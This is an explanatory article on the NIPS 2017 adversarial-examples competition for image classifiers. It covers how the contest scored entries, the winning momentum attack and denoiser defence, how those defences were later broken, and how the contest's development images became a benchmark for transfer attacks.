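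Untargeted attacks also earned points for errors they had not caused, because the formula compared a defence's answer with the true label without checking whether the defence had classified the source image correctly. An attack that returned every image unchanged would have scored a point whenever a defence misclassified the original. In a test by Sharma and colleagues on the DEV set, the winning defence misclassified 1.7% of the unchanged images. Targeted attacks gained little this way, because the mistaken label had to match the target class. The unearned points did little harm within the contest, as all attacks faced the same images and defences.

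### The 2018 challenge

The follow-up contest, the Adversarial Vision Challenge of 2018, which Kurakin also helped organise, let attackers query the models they were attacking. According to its final report, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), an attack could send a model up to 1,000 images for every source image and received only the label the model chose. Brendel and colleagues considered the defenders' task in 2017 "much simpler", because a defence then had to resist only generic adversarial examples, not ones tailored to it.

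In 2018, attacks had to find the smallest change that would fool a model, whereas in 2017 they only had to fool it within a fixed limit. The size of a change was its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. An attack's score was the median size over all images and the five best models, so a lower score was better. To score a model, the organisers took the smallest change with which any of the five best attacks had fooled it on each image. The model's score was the median of these sizes, so a higher score was better.

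Choosing the best attack separately for each image can give a defence a lower score than the 2017 worst-case score, which is based on one attack for the whole set. In the invented table, defence T labels 90 images correctly under attack P and 50 under attack Q, so its worst-case score is 50%. If an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image, T is correct only on the images where both fail, which could be as few as 40.

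Two rules in 2018 closed gaps in the 2017 procedure. Classifiers had to treat each image separately, without memory of earlier ones, which excluded defences that read a whole batch, such as toshi-k's. They also had to give the same answer to the same image every time, which excluded defences like the random resizing that came second in 2017. Failures were also handled differently. If a model produced an error on a legitimate image, the attacker got credit for an adversarial example. If an attack failed, the organisers entered a plain grey image as its result.

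Queries made the 2018 contest require much more computation, because an attack that adapts to its victim must be rerun against each one. Brendel and colleagues calculated that 100 attacks and 100 models, with 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, would require two billion queries, or up to 925 days on a single graphics processor at 40 milliseconds each. They reduced this to at most 82 days by testing all the pairs on ten images, discarding the weaker half of the entries and repeating with more images. The 2018 images were also smaller, at 64 by 64 pixels, and came from only 200 classes.

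## Which methods won, and what did the scores show?

TSAIL, a team of six from Tsinghua University in Beijing, won all three tracks. The table gives the final scores reported by Kurakin and colleagues, including those of the best sample programs the organisers supplied as baselines.

| Track | Entries | Winner | Runner-up | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | 91 | 0.782 (TSAIL) | 0.777 (Sangxia Huang) | 0.346 (FGSM, 44th) |
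| Targeted attack | 65 | 0.402 (TSAIL) | 0.369 (Sangxia Huang) | 0.200 (targeted I-FGSM with 20 steps, 24th) |
| Defence | 107 | 0.953 (TSAIL) | 0.924 (iyswim) | 0.773 (adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, 56th) |

The scores for first and fourth place in the untargeted track differed by only 0.013. The defence track had a clearer winner, TSAIL, which mislabelled 4.7% of the altered images, against 7.6% for the runner-up and 22.7% for the baseline. About half the entrants did worse than the baseline, which was an unmodified public network.

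The best attack succeeded 78% of the time, and the best defence was right 95% of the time. Both scores could be high because each was an average over all the opposing entries, many of which were weak. The defence's average also included targeted attacks, which the organisers found much weaker than untargeted ones.

### The winning attack

TSAIL's attack, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method or MI-FGSM, is I-FGSM with one change. I-FGSM uses each gradient for a single step and then discards it, whereas MI-FGSM keeps a running total of the gradients and follows the sign of the total. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, the team's paper on the method, Dong and colleagues give the update as

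gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total g starts at zero, and the step size α is ε divided by the number of steps. Each gradient is divided by ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, to put all the gradients on the same scale, since their sizes vary a lot from step to step. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep. With μ = 0, the method is the same as I-FGSM. With μ = 1, the value TSAIL used, g is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. Only the sign of g matters, so using their average would give the same update.

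Suppose a red value starts at 120 and moves by 1.6 at each of four steps, and its scaled gradients, in some small unit, are 3, −1, −1 and 2. I-FGSM uses the sign of each gradient, so it moves the value up, down, down and up, back to 120. MI-FGSM uses the sign of the running total, which is 3, 2, 1 and then 3, so it moves the value up four times, to 126.4.

Dong and colleagues argue that momentum helps an attack transfer because different models draw similar but not identical boundaries between classes, so a surrogate's loss has some small peaks that other models lack. I-FGSM can get stuck on one of these peaks, producing an image that fools the surrogate but not other models, while accumulated gradients can carry the image past it. As evidence, they measured successive changes to the image and found that their directions were more similar with momentum than without.

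They also mention a simpler explanation. Steps that keep to one direction end farther from the source image, as the red value did in the example, so some of MI-FGSM's benefit may come from changing an image more in total under the same perturbation limit, rather than from choosing better changes. The paper does not separate the two effects. Its experiments with a limit on L2 distance can't separate them either, because the attack takes ten steps of fixed length and reaches that limit only if they all point the same way.

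The benefit itself is large. Dong and colleagues made adversarial examples on Inception-v3 with a limit of 16/255, using ImageNet validation images that all their models classified correctly. The iterative attacks took ten steps. These are the untargeted success rates:

| Attack | Inception-v3 (the surrogate itself) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained |
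|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM more than doubled its success rate against the three normally trained victim models, without lowering it on the surrogate. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, I-FGSM transferred less and less, while MI-FGSM's success rate stayed high. Neither attack, when built from a single surrogate, had much success against a network trained on adversarial examples (last column).

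TSAIL's other main device was to attack several surrogates at once. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The team took a weighted average of the surrogates' logits,

l(x) = Σₖ wₖ · lₖ(x)

where lₖ(x) holds the logits of surrogate k and the weights wₖ add up to 1, and then attacked this average as though it were one model. An alteration that fools several models together is more likely to fool another.

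I-FGSM with the best single surrogate succeeded against Inception-v3 37.8% of the time. Adding momentum raised this to 69.8%, and using three surrogates without momentum raised it to 72.1%, so the extra surrogates helped about as much as momentum did. Combining the two raised the rate to 87.9%. Averaging the surrogates' probabilities instead of their logits lowered this to 83.3%, and averaging their losses lowered it to 81.9%.

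Combining surrogates also made attacks on adversarially trained networks more effective. MI-FGSM, using six surrogates and twenty steps, fooled three such networks on 23% to 40% of images when each was held out in turn. In the competition, the team used ten steps and eight surrogates, four trained normally and four adversarially.

### Did the targeted attacks transfer at all?

TSAIL earned its targeted score of 0.402 by attacking several commonly used networks, including the public Inception-ResNet-v2 that many defenders adopted. The team writes in the organisers' report that it chose this approach because it had observed no transfer of its targeted examples, which suggests that the score is not evidence of transfer.

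In the appendix to their paper, Dong and colleagues tested targeted MI-FGSM at 48/255, three times the largest limit in the contest, with six surrogates and one held-out victim. It produced the target class on 11% to 18% of images for ordinary victims and on less than 1% for adversarially trained ones. The third-placed team, FatFingers, made targeted examples on single models and found that they almost never produced the target class on others. Transfer to unfamiliar networks can hardly explain TSAIL's average of 40% at 16/255 or less. More probably, many of the defences contained a network that TSAIL had used as a surrogate.

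### The winning defence

TSAIL's defence passes every image through a second neural network, a denoiser, before classifying it. The denoiser estimates the noise that an attacker has added and subtracts it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first tried the obvious way of training such a network, which is to make its output x̂ match the clean image x pixel by pixel. The loss to minimise is then

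L = ‖x̂ − x‖₁

At a limit of 16/255, the denoiser removed most of the noise and made Inception-v3 better at classifying adversarial examples made on another model, but it did not help with examples made on Inception-v3 itself. On those, it cut the average distance from the clean image from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but Inception-v3 classified only 13.8% of the denoised images correctly, compared with 14.4% without the denoiser. Liao and colleagues found that the remaining noise, though tiny in the pixels, grew through the classifier's layers until it was nearly as disruptive as the original attack.

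So they changed what the denoiser had to match. The new loss compares the values inside the classifier:

L = ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖₁

where fₗ(x) stands for the values that image x produces in layer l of the classifier. Training goes as follows.

1. Take a clean photograph and an adversarial version of it.
2. Run the adversarial version through the denoiser.
3. Run the clean photograph and the denoised image through the classifier, and compare the values in a late layer.
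4. Adjust the denoiser to bring the two sets of values closer, leaving the classifier as it is.

The procedure needs no labels because the clean photograph serves as the target. For the competition, the team compared values in the last convolutional layer, just before the classifier combines features into class scores. The table below shows accuracy at 16/255. Half the adversarial examples came from FGSM and half from I-FGSM with four steps.

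| Defence of Inception-v3 | Unaltered images | Examples made on Inception-v3 | Examples made on Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Adversarial training, no denoiser | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser trained on features | 76.1% | 67.4% | 71.8% |

Liao and colleagues also found that a denoiser trained to match the classifier's logits produced images that were farther from the clean photographs, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images had been. They concluded that the network removes part of the attacker's noise and adds a perturbation of its own that makes the image easier to classify.

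A denoiser trained with one classifier could protect another. With the Inception-v3 denoiser in front of it, a ResNet correctly classified 72.7% of the adversarial examples made on Inception-v4, compared with 74.6% with a denoiser trained for the ResNet itself. The competition entry averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser trained on fourteen kinds of attack. Two of the four classifiers had also undergone adversarial training, so the denoisers' contribution can't be determined from the entry's score of 0.953.

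### Other leading entries

The runner-up's result is easier to interpret because the team, iyswim, used the same network as the organisers' best baseline and added only random changes to the input. They resized each image to a random size between 310 and 330 pixels, padded it with black to 331, flipped it half the time, and averaged the network's outputs over thirty such versions. The team reasoned that an iterative attack fits its alteration closely to one network, so a small shift or change of scale might make the alteration ineffective. The random changes raised the score from 0.773 to 0.924 without retraining.

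Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth, put a median filter in front of several public adversarially trained networks. The filter replaces each pixel value with the median of a two-by-two window. In one test, he attacked four of these networks together without the filter, and they misclassified every image. With the filter, they misclassified 39%, so an attacker who had guessed the exact networks but didn't know about the filter would have lost most of the advantage.

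Huang, who placed second in both attack tracks, slightly rotated, stretched or tilted the image at random before computing each gradient, so that the alteration had to work on many versions of it. He also saved time by dropping undefended surrogates from the later steps, since most of them were fooled within three or four steps. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, his untargeted attack fooled Inception-v4 on 91.7% of images and two adversarially trained networks on 62.8% and 58.1%. None of these three networks was among his surrogates. He had to leave the random changes out of his targeted attack because with them even the surrogates rarely predicted the target class.

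### Average against worst case

The worst-case scores put the entries in a very different order.

| Entry | Rank | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defences** | | | |
| TSAIL | 1 | 0.953 | 0.118 |
| iyswim | 2 | 0.924 | 0.252 |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 0.915 | 0.267 |
| Berdibekov | 4 | 0.912 | 0.292 |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 0.911 | 0.068 |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 0.872 | 0.536 |
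| Best baseline | 56 | 0.773 | 0.019 |
| **Untargeted attacks** | | | |
| TSAIL | 1 | 0.782 | 0.136 |
| Huang | 2 | 0.777 | 0.341 |
| Stanford & Sun | 3 | 0.774 | 0.272 |
| Preferred Networks | 4 | 0.769 | 0.135 |

TSAIL's defence labelled only 592 of the 5,000 images correctly against its hardest opponent. Moraes's defence, ranked 24th, labelled at least 2,679 correctly against every attack, the highest minimum of any defence. Among the top four, each defence after the first had a higher worst-case score than the one ranked above it.

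Such a collapse had little effect on the average, which covered 145 attacks. Without the attack that caused it, TSAIL's average would have been about 0.959 instead of 0.953. Kurakin and colleagues do not name that attack or describe how Moraes's defence worked, though that defence may have been the most interesting entry in the track.

Huang missed first place in the untargeted track by less than half a percentage point, but his attack fooled every defence on at least 34% of the images, whereas TSAIL's fooled its hardest opponent on only 14%. The attack by toshi-k came fifth on average but fooled every defence on at least 33.2% of the images. It smoothed the gradients spatially, so that neighbouring pixels changed in similar ways, which toshi-k believed helped the attack transfer. Huang's random transformations and toshi-k's smoothing both discourage alterations that depend on the exact position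 of each pixel, and many defences were built to disturb such alterations. That would explain why both attacks had good worst cases, though two entries are limited evidence.

Every targeted attack had a worst-case score of 0, which means only that there was at least one defence it never made predict the target class. A broken defence that labelled every image "background" would produce the same score.

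Even the most dependable defence misclassified nearly half the images against one of the attacks. Given such worst cases, the organisers seem optimistic in taking the average scores as a sign that practical systems might become reasonably robust when the attacker has no access to the model.

### What became of the leading defences?

Within months of the contest, researchers with full access to the models had broken the ideas behind both top defences, reducing accuracy to roughly zero. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) chose these two defences because of their top scores. When the researchers attacked the classifier alone and passed the resulting images to the denoiser, the defended model still classified 75% of them correctly at a limit of 2/255, half the smallest limit used in the contest. But the denoiser is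 also a neural network, so an attacker can compute the gradient through the denoiser and classifier together. Attacks using that gradient reduced accuracy to 0% at the same limit.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, got the same result with the code and trained models that TSAIL had released. They attacked the defense end to end with projected gradient descent, an existing method closely related to I-FGSM. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and its targeted version produced the chosen class every time. The competition entry averaged four such models, but an average of networks also has a gradient, so there is little reason to think the entry would have resisted the attack.

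Random resizing is slightly harder to attack, because the attacker can't know which size will be used. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, averaged the gradient over many random choices, so that the alteration worked for nearly all of them. The defence's inventors had reported 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack and had called an attack over many more random patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% at about 8/255, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. Uesato and colleagues used the same approach to reduce it to about 1% at 2/255. Both groups tested random resizing by itself, whereas iyswim had combined it with adversarial training, so these figures don't apply exactly to iyswim's entry.

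One could object that the contest never promised protection against an attacker with full access, and Liao and colleagues had argued that such attacks are less likely in practice. They also reported good results against "white-box" attacks, but acknowledged in a footnote that these were "oblivious" attacks, computed without regard to the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini reply that security against oblivious attackers is of no practical use, since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. They add that even an attacker without the model's parameters may know what kind of defence it has.

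Uesato and colleagues are kinder to the contest. They credit it with real progress against attackers who know nothing of the defence, while arguing that much of the reported progress against informed attackers was illusory. They call the gap between a model's measured risk and its true risk *obscurity*. In terms of accuracy,

obscurity = accuracy under the attack used − accuracy under the most harmful alterations allowed

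For the denoiser at 2/255, the difference is 75% − 0%, or 75 percentage points. Any attack gives only an upper bound on the accuracy a defence can guarantee, and here the bound was useless. The contest used 145 attacks instead of one, which tightens the bound, but attackers who can't see a defence may all miss the same weakness.

The leading defences soon failed against uninformed attackers too. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) describes a transfer attack that aims to fool a surrogate on many slightly shifted copies of an image at once. Convolutional networks respond to small shifts in nearly the same way, so the attacker needs to compute only one gradient and blur it, much as toshi-k had done in 2017. The strongest version also uses momentum and the runner-up's defence, random resizing and padding. The experiment used four ordinary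 surrogates, the DEV set and a limit of 16/255.

| Untargeted attack | TSAIL's denoiser (1st) | Random resizing (2nd) | Third-placed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.6% | 32.8% | 43.9% |
| Blurred gradients, momentum and random resizing | 82.6% | 81.4% | 83.1% |

These rates show that an attacker with no access to the three leading defences, and using no adversarially trained surrogate models, could fool all three on more than 80% of images. The rates are not comparable with the contest's averages.

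Despite these results, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes the denoiser as making a model more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks, and cites its first place in the contest. MI-FGSM's lasting reputation is better deserved. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses it both as a baseline and as a component of a new attack, along with seven other momentum-based methods.

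## How did the development images become a standard benchmark?

After the contest, leading entrants went back to ImageNet for their source images. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM on an ILSVRC validation sample. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used a larger sample of 5,000 images, resized to 299 by 299 pixels. Their attack, usually called DIM, borrows random resizing and padding from the contest's second-placed defence. At each step, it randomly either transforms the image this way or leaves it unchanged before computing the gradient.

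The two papers used the same seven networks and reported results for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM's success rate with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the victim was 48.8% in the first paper and 36.6% in the second. Xie and colleagues had also set ε at 15/255 instead of 16/255 and taken more steps, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the images. Luo, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, later measured 42.4% for the same pair on the DEV set. Using the same images would at least remove one source of disagreement.

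Sharma and colleagues ran tests on the DEV set in 2018 while preparing for another contest. In 2019 Dong and three co-authors used it in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, which introduced blurred gradients. Their best attack fooled eight defences, including the top three from the NIPS contest, 82% of the time on average. Anyone who wanted to compare a new attack with those results now had a reason to use the same images.

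The set was also practical to use because it was public, came with a list of licences, and had images of a size that suited the models of the time. Six of the seven networks in the two 2018 papers belong to the Inception family, which takes 299-pixel images. Using only a thousand images also reduces computing time. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) needed 2.3 seconds to make one adversarial example in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*. At that speed, the DEV set takes 38 minutes, while the full ILSVRC validation set of 50,000 images takes 32 hours. Researchers repeat the run for every attack and surrogate in a table.

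The supplied target classes became useful when researchers returned to targeted transfer attacks, which had hardly worked in 2017. Wei and colleagues took their experimental settings from a 2021 paper by Zhao, Liu and Larson, who blamed the poor results partly on stopping too early. Zhao's team allowed 300 steps and changed the loss. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the surrogate's probability for the target class. Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, which approaches zero as p approaches 1. Their loss is the negative of that logit, so its derivative stays at −1.

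Wei and colleagues measured the effect of both changes. They attacked DenseNet-121 with images crafted on ResNet-50, combining momentum, random resizing and blurred gradients. With the usual loss, the targeted success rate rose from 27.1% after 20 steps to 44.3% after 300. With the logit loss, it rose from 30.4% to 71.8%.

By 2025 researchers no longer felt they had to justify the choice of images. Luo and colleagues call the set "widely used", and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it "commonly used in earlier studies". *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a standard benchmark for transferability evaluation", although its attack has little in common with those of 2017. The attack alters images through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and has no perturbation limit. Pan, Chen and colleagues also shrink the images to 224 by 224 pixels,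 so the original fit with Inception matters little. Wang and colleagues' 2026 review uses the set too, and other researchers have used it with vision-language models.

### The usual protocol and the 2017 rules

Most of the settings now used with the images come from a paper by Dong and colleagues, who used a sample of ILSVRC validation images instead. Luo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use the same values as that paper, with ε = 16/255, ten steps of ε/10 and a momentum decay factor of 1.0. For targeted attacks, many authors follow the 2021 settings, with 300 steps of 2/255. The table compares this protocol with the rules Kurakin and colleagues set for the final round.

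| | 2017 final round | Usual protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000, secret | 1,000, public |
| Perturbation limit | 4, 8, 12 or 16/255, drawn for each batch | 16/255 |
| Computation | 500 seconds per 100 images | No time limit; ten steps, or often 300 if targeted |
| True labels | Hidden from the attack | Available to the attack |
| Surrogates | Any number, chosen by the entrant | Usually one, named in the table |
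| Victims | Other entrants' defences, unknown to the attacker | Public models, chosen by the attack's authors |
| Who runs the test | The organisers | The attack's authors |
| Result | One average over all eligible defences | A separate rate for each victim |

The fixed limit of 16/255 is the largest of the four that the organisers used. Dong and colleagues found that the success rate on an unfamiliar victim model grows roughly linearly with ε. If so, the average rate over the contest's four limits would be close to the rate at their mean, 10/255, and the rate at 16/255 would be well above it. Papers seldom report results for smaller limits in their main tables, though Wei and colleagues repeated their experiments at 8/255 and saw a similar pattern.

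Attacks with the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation. In each of its ten steps, the attack by Zhang and colleagues samples twenty points near the current image and computes four gradients for each, for a total of 800 per image. MI-FGSM with one surrogate computes ten. TSAIL's winning entry computed eighty, ten for each of eight surrogates, and took a median of 4.2 seconds per image. At that speed, 800 gradients would take 42 seconds, more than eight times what the contest allowed. This estimate is rough because Inception-v3 alone is faster than the average of TSAIL's eight networks. Several of the rival attacks in the same paper also sample twenty points per step, so the gap in computation is smaller for them than for MI-FGSM.

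A time limit can also determine which attack looks better. Wei and colleagues' method adds randomly cropped copies of the image to the calculation, so that the alteration works on any part of the picture. With the usual loss and 300 steps, it raises the success rate of targeted attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 from 44.3% to 54.2%, but with 20 steps it lowers the rate from 27.1% to 6.2%. In 2017 toshi-k had time for only 15 steps, and the method would have looked ineffective under such a limit.

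The most important change, to my mind the reader's as much as the specialist's, concerns the victims.

Luo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues still test their attacks on the contest's three best defences, eight years after the competition. The teams that built those defences were trying to win in 2017, but the public models stay the same however many papers report attacks on them. Zhang and colleagues also tested a less familiar target, Baidu's commercial image recognition service, and report a lead of at least five percentage points over the other attacks. They sent it only sixty images, so five points amount to three images.

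The protocol is better than the contest for comparing attack methods, because contest scores also depended on how well entrants guessed the defenders' networks. When every attack in a table starts from the same single surrogate, a difference between two rows comes from the methods and their settings.

### What a fixed set secures

If two attacks run on the same images, with the same target classes and victims, a researcher can compare them image by image. Suppose attack A fools a victim on 700 images and attack B on 680. B might succeed only where A does, which would make B redundant, or it might succeed on 100 images where A fails, in which case an attacker would gain by trying both. A researcher who tested the attacks on separate samples of images couldn't tell which was true. Using the same images also makes small differences easier to detect, because neither attack gets an easier set.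 Published tables usually give only the totals, so a reader has to run the code to compare the attacks this way.

A shared protocol also lets one group check another's baselines. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning targeted adversarial examples, reports success rates for an attack with the usual loss. The results cover six pairs of surrogate and victim models that also appear in Wei and colleagues' table.

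| Surrogate → victim | Wei and colleagues, 300 steps | *Two Heads Are Better Than One* |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 44.3% | 44.9% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 18.4% | 19.0% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| DenseNet-121 → Inception-v3 | 3.2% | 2.3% |

No pair differs by more than 1.1 points. Such close agreement would be unlikely unless the two groups had used the same, or nearly the same, images, targets and settings. By contrast, the two MI-FGSM figures from 2018 were twelve points apart.

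### Tuning to a thousand public images

The contest had a secret second set of images as a check on tuning. Researchers who publish results on the DEV set have no such check, and they do tune their attacks. Wei and colleagues compared sixteen settings for the size of the cropped copies, and twenty combinations of network layer and loss weight, by their average success on the victim models. Luo and colleagues chose the strength of their image mixing in the same way. Neither paper describes separate images for tuning.

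Researchers were tuning attacks on victim models before the benchmark existed. Dong and colleagues tried 21 values of the momentum decay factor, from 0 to 2, and kept 1.0 because success on three victims peaked there. With 1,000 images, that required 63,000 predictions from the victims. The finished attack doesn't query the victims, but Dong and colleagues had already used their predictions to tune it.

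An invented example gives a sense of how much such tuning could inflate a result. Suppose a researcher tries twenty equally good variants of an attack, and any two of them give different results on a tenth of the images. On 1,000 images, the difference between two variants then has a standard deviation of √(0.1/1,000), or one percentage point. Each variant differs from their common level by about 0.7 points, and the best of the twenty will on average look 1.3 points better than it is. Luo and colleagues report an average lead of 3.1 points over the best earlier attack when Inception-v3 is the surrogate, and Pan and colleagues report a lead of 1.8 points with ResNet-50. Tuning could account for a fair part of leads like these, but not for the effect of momentum, which more than doubled some success rates.

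The same selection happens across the field. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) lists more than fifty works on making adversarial examples transfer better. Not all of them used the DEV set, but among those that did, an idea that happened to suit those photographs was more likely to be published and to become a component of later attacks. The older attacks in a comparison have often been tuned similarly, though, which cancels some of the new attack's advantage.

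There is some evidence that large gains also hold on different images. Xie and colleagues used experiments on ImageNet photographs to choose how often to resize the image. They then followed the contest's procedure on 5,000 other images. These were probably the FINAL set, since the number and size of the images match and the paper reports official contest results beside its own. Adding random resizing to MI-FGSM raised the average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0%. Three of the six victims were also surrogates, and the attacks nearly always fooled them. On the other three, which were the contest's best defences, the average rose from 35.7% to 51.4%.

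Pan and colleagues come closer to testing a recent ranking. Besides the DEV set, they used CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs, and Stanford Cars. These are their average success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, leaving out the surrogate itself:

| Attack | DEV set | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDATA | 62.7% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| DiffAttack | 60.9% | 82.0% | 85.9% |
| DiffAdvMAP | 60.9% | 82.9% | 84.9% |
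| VENOM | 55.6% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| PI-FGSM | 48.7% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| cAdv | 40.9% | 61.9% | 37.2% |
| DI-FGSM | 40.5% | 61.8% | 68.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 39.4% | 62.3% | 61.2% |

The same three attacks lead on all three collections, but IDATA's margin shrinks to 1.1 points on birds and 0.4 on cars. The order of the other attacks changes, and cAdv, which alters colours, falls far behind on cars. These differences can't be attributed to tuning, because the classes and victim models changed along with the photographs, and recolouring may simply be less effective on cars.

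None of these papers tests whether attacks tuned on the DEV set keep their ranking on new photographs when everything else is unchanged. Such a test would require collecting new images by the organisers' procedure, with the same mix of classes and the same way of assigning targets, then running the published attacks on both sets with the same settings, surrogates, victims and perturbation limit. MI-FGSM would be a good control, because Dong and colleagues tuned it on ImageNet's photographs. If all the success rates rose or fell together, the new images would just be easier or harder. If the newer attacks lost much of their lead over MI-FGSM, they had probably been fitted to the DEV set. Running the attacks on the old images against new victims would show how far authors had fitted them to the usual models. The FINAL set would serve well as the new images if the files survive and nobody has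 tuned an attack on them.

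## How much does a targeted success rate depend on the target classes?

Changing only the target classes, with the same attack, photographs and models, can move a success rate from 38% to under 2%. Gao, Cheng and colleagues measured this range in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021), and give the example that it is easier to make a model call a cat a dog than an airplane. Cats and dogs share fur, ears and four legs, so a photograph of a cat already gives the class "dog" some support, and the attacker has less to add.

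The model's own probabilities show how much is missing. Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with a function called softmax, under which the gap between the logits of two classes a and b is

z_a − z_b = ln(p_a / p_b)

Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 80%, "dog" 8% and "airplane" one in a million. To reach "dog", the attacker has to close a gap in log-probability of ln 10 ≈ 2.3. For "airplane", the gap is ln 800,000 ≈ 13.6. The gaps may differ in another model, but "airplane" will be far from "cat" in nearly every model.

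### Rules for choosing a target

Authors choose target classes by several rules, and two papers may both report "the targeted success rate" under different ones.

| Rule | Target class |
|---|---|
| Supplied | The label in the DEV set's target column |
| Random | A class drawn at random for each image |
| By rank | The class in a given place, such as 10th, when a model sorts all the classes by its confidence in them for the unaltered image |
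| Least likely | The class that comes last in that order |
| Fixed list | The same few classes for every image |

When an image is correctly classified, the true class ranks first, so the second-ranked class is usually the easiest target, and targeting it differs little from an untargeted attack. Rankings depend on the model that produces them, so "least likely" fully describes a target class only if the paper names the model.

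### Success by rank

Gao and colleagues used 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, not the DEV set. They took five from each class and kept only images that all four of their networks classified correctly. They generated adversarial examples on DenseNet-121 and tested them on ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 0.07 (about 18/255) and twenty steps per attack.

Their own method, the Pair-wise Alignment Attack or PAA, works on a hidden layer of the surrogate. It picks a photograph of the target class from a gallery of twenty per class, then alters the source image until the layer responds to both in a similar way. The layer produces a vector of numbers for each position in an image. An earlier attack compared the two images position by position, so that a dog on the right counted as far from a cat on the left. PAA ignores position and compares the two collections of vectors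 as wholes. With s for vectors from the altered image and t for vectors from the target photograph,

distance = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 · mean k(s, t)

where each mean covers all pairs and k measures how similar two vectors are. The most successful version used a polynomial kernel, k(s, t) = (s·t)². A cheaper variant, GAA, matches only the mean and variance of each channel in the layer. The table gives their success rates beside those of MI-FGSM, the 2017 winner's attack.

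| Attack | 2nd | 10th | 100th | 500th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, polynomial kernel | 37.98% | 21.10% | 11.2% | 5.12% | 1.74% |
| GAA | 28.38% | 14.38% | 7.6% | 3.78% | 0.78% |
| MI-FGSM | 52.78% | 23.62% | 5.24% | 0.88% | 0.22% |

PAA's success rate falls by a factor of 22 from the easiest class to the hardest, and MI-FGSM's by a factor of 240. The choice of targets therefore also determines which attack looks better. MI-FGSM leads at the 2nd and 10th ranks, and PAA leads at the other three. Gao and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

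An average over mixed targets can hide these differences. If half the images in a set had their 2nd-ranked class as the target and half had their 500th, PAA would score (37.98 + 5.12)/2 = 21.55%, almost exactly its rate on a set where every target ranks 10th. MI-FGSM would score 26.83% on the mixed set and appear to be the stronger attack, despite succeeding on fewer than 1% of the images with 500th-ranked targets. On a mixture of these two ranks, MI-FGSM scores higher than PAA whenever 2nd-ranked targets make up more than about 22% of the set.

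A success rate on random targets also averages over easy and hard classes. When each image was given a random target class, the same pair of models gave 6.08% for PAA and 2.44% for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM's figure is nearly three times its rate for the 500th-ranked class, the middle of the list, because a few of the random targets rank near the top and raise the average. Ranks 2 to 100 contain only about a tenth of the classes, but if success falls steadily with rank, they account for at least 0.5 of the 2.44 percentage points.

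### Why twenty steps misled

The low rates in that table are partly due to running the attacks for only twenty steps. Most work on targeted transfer attacks used twenty or fewer, a habit carried over from untargeted attacks, which converge much faster. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020; final version 2021) introduced the 300-step setting and showed that comparisons made at twenty steps can rank attacks in the wrong order.

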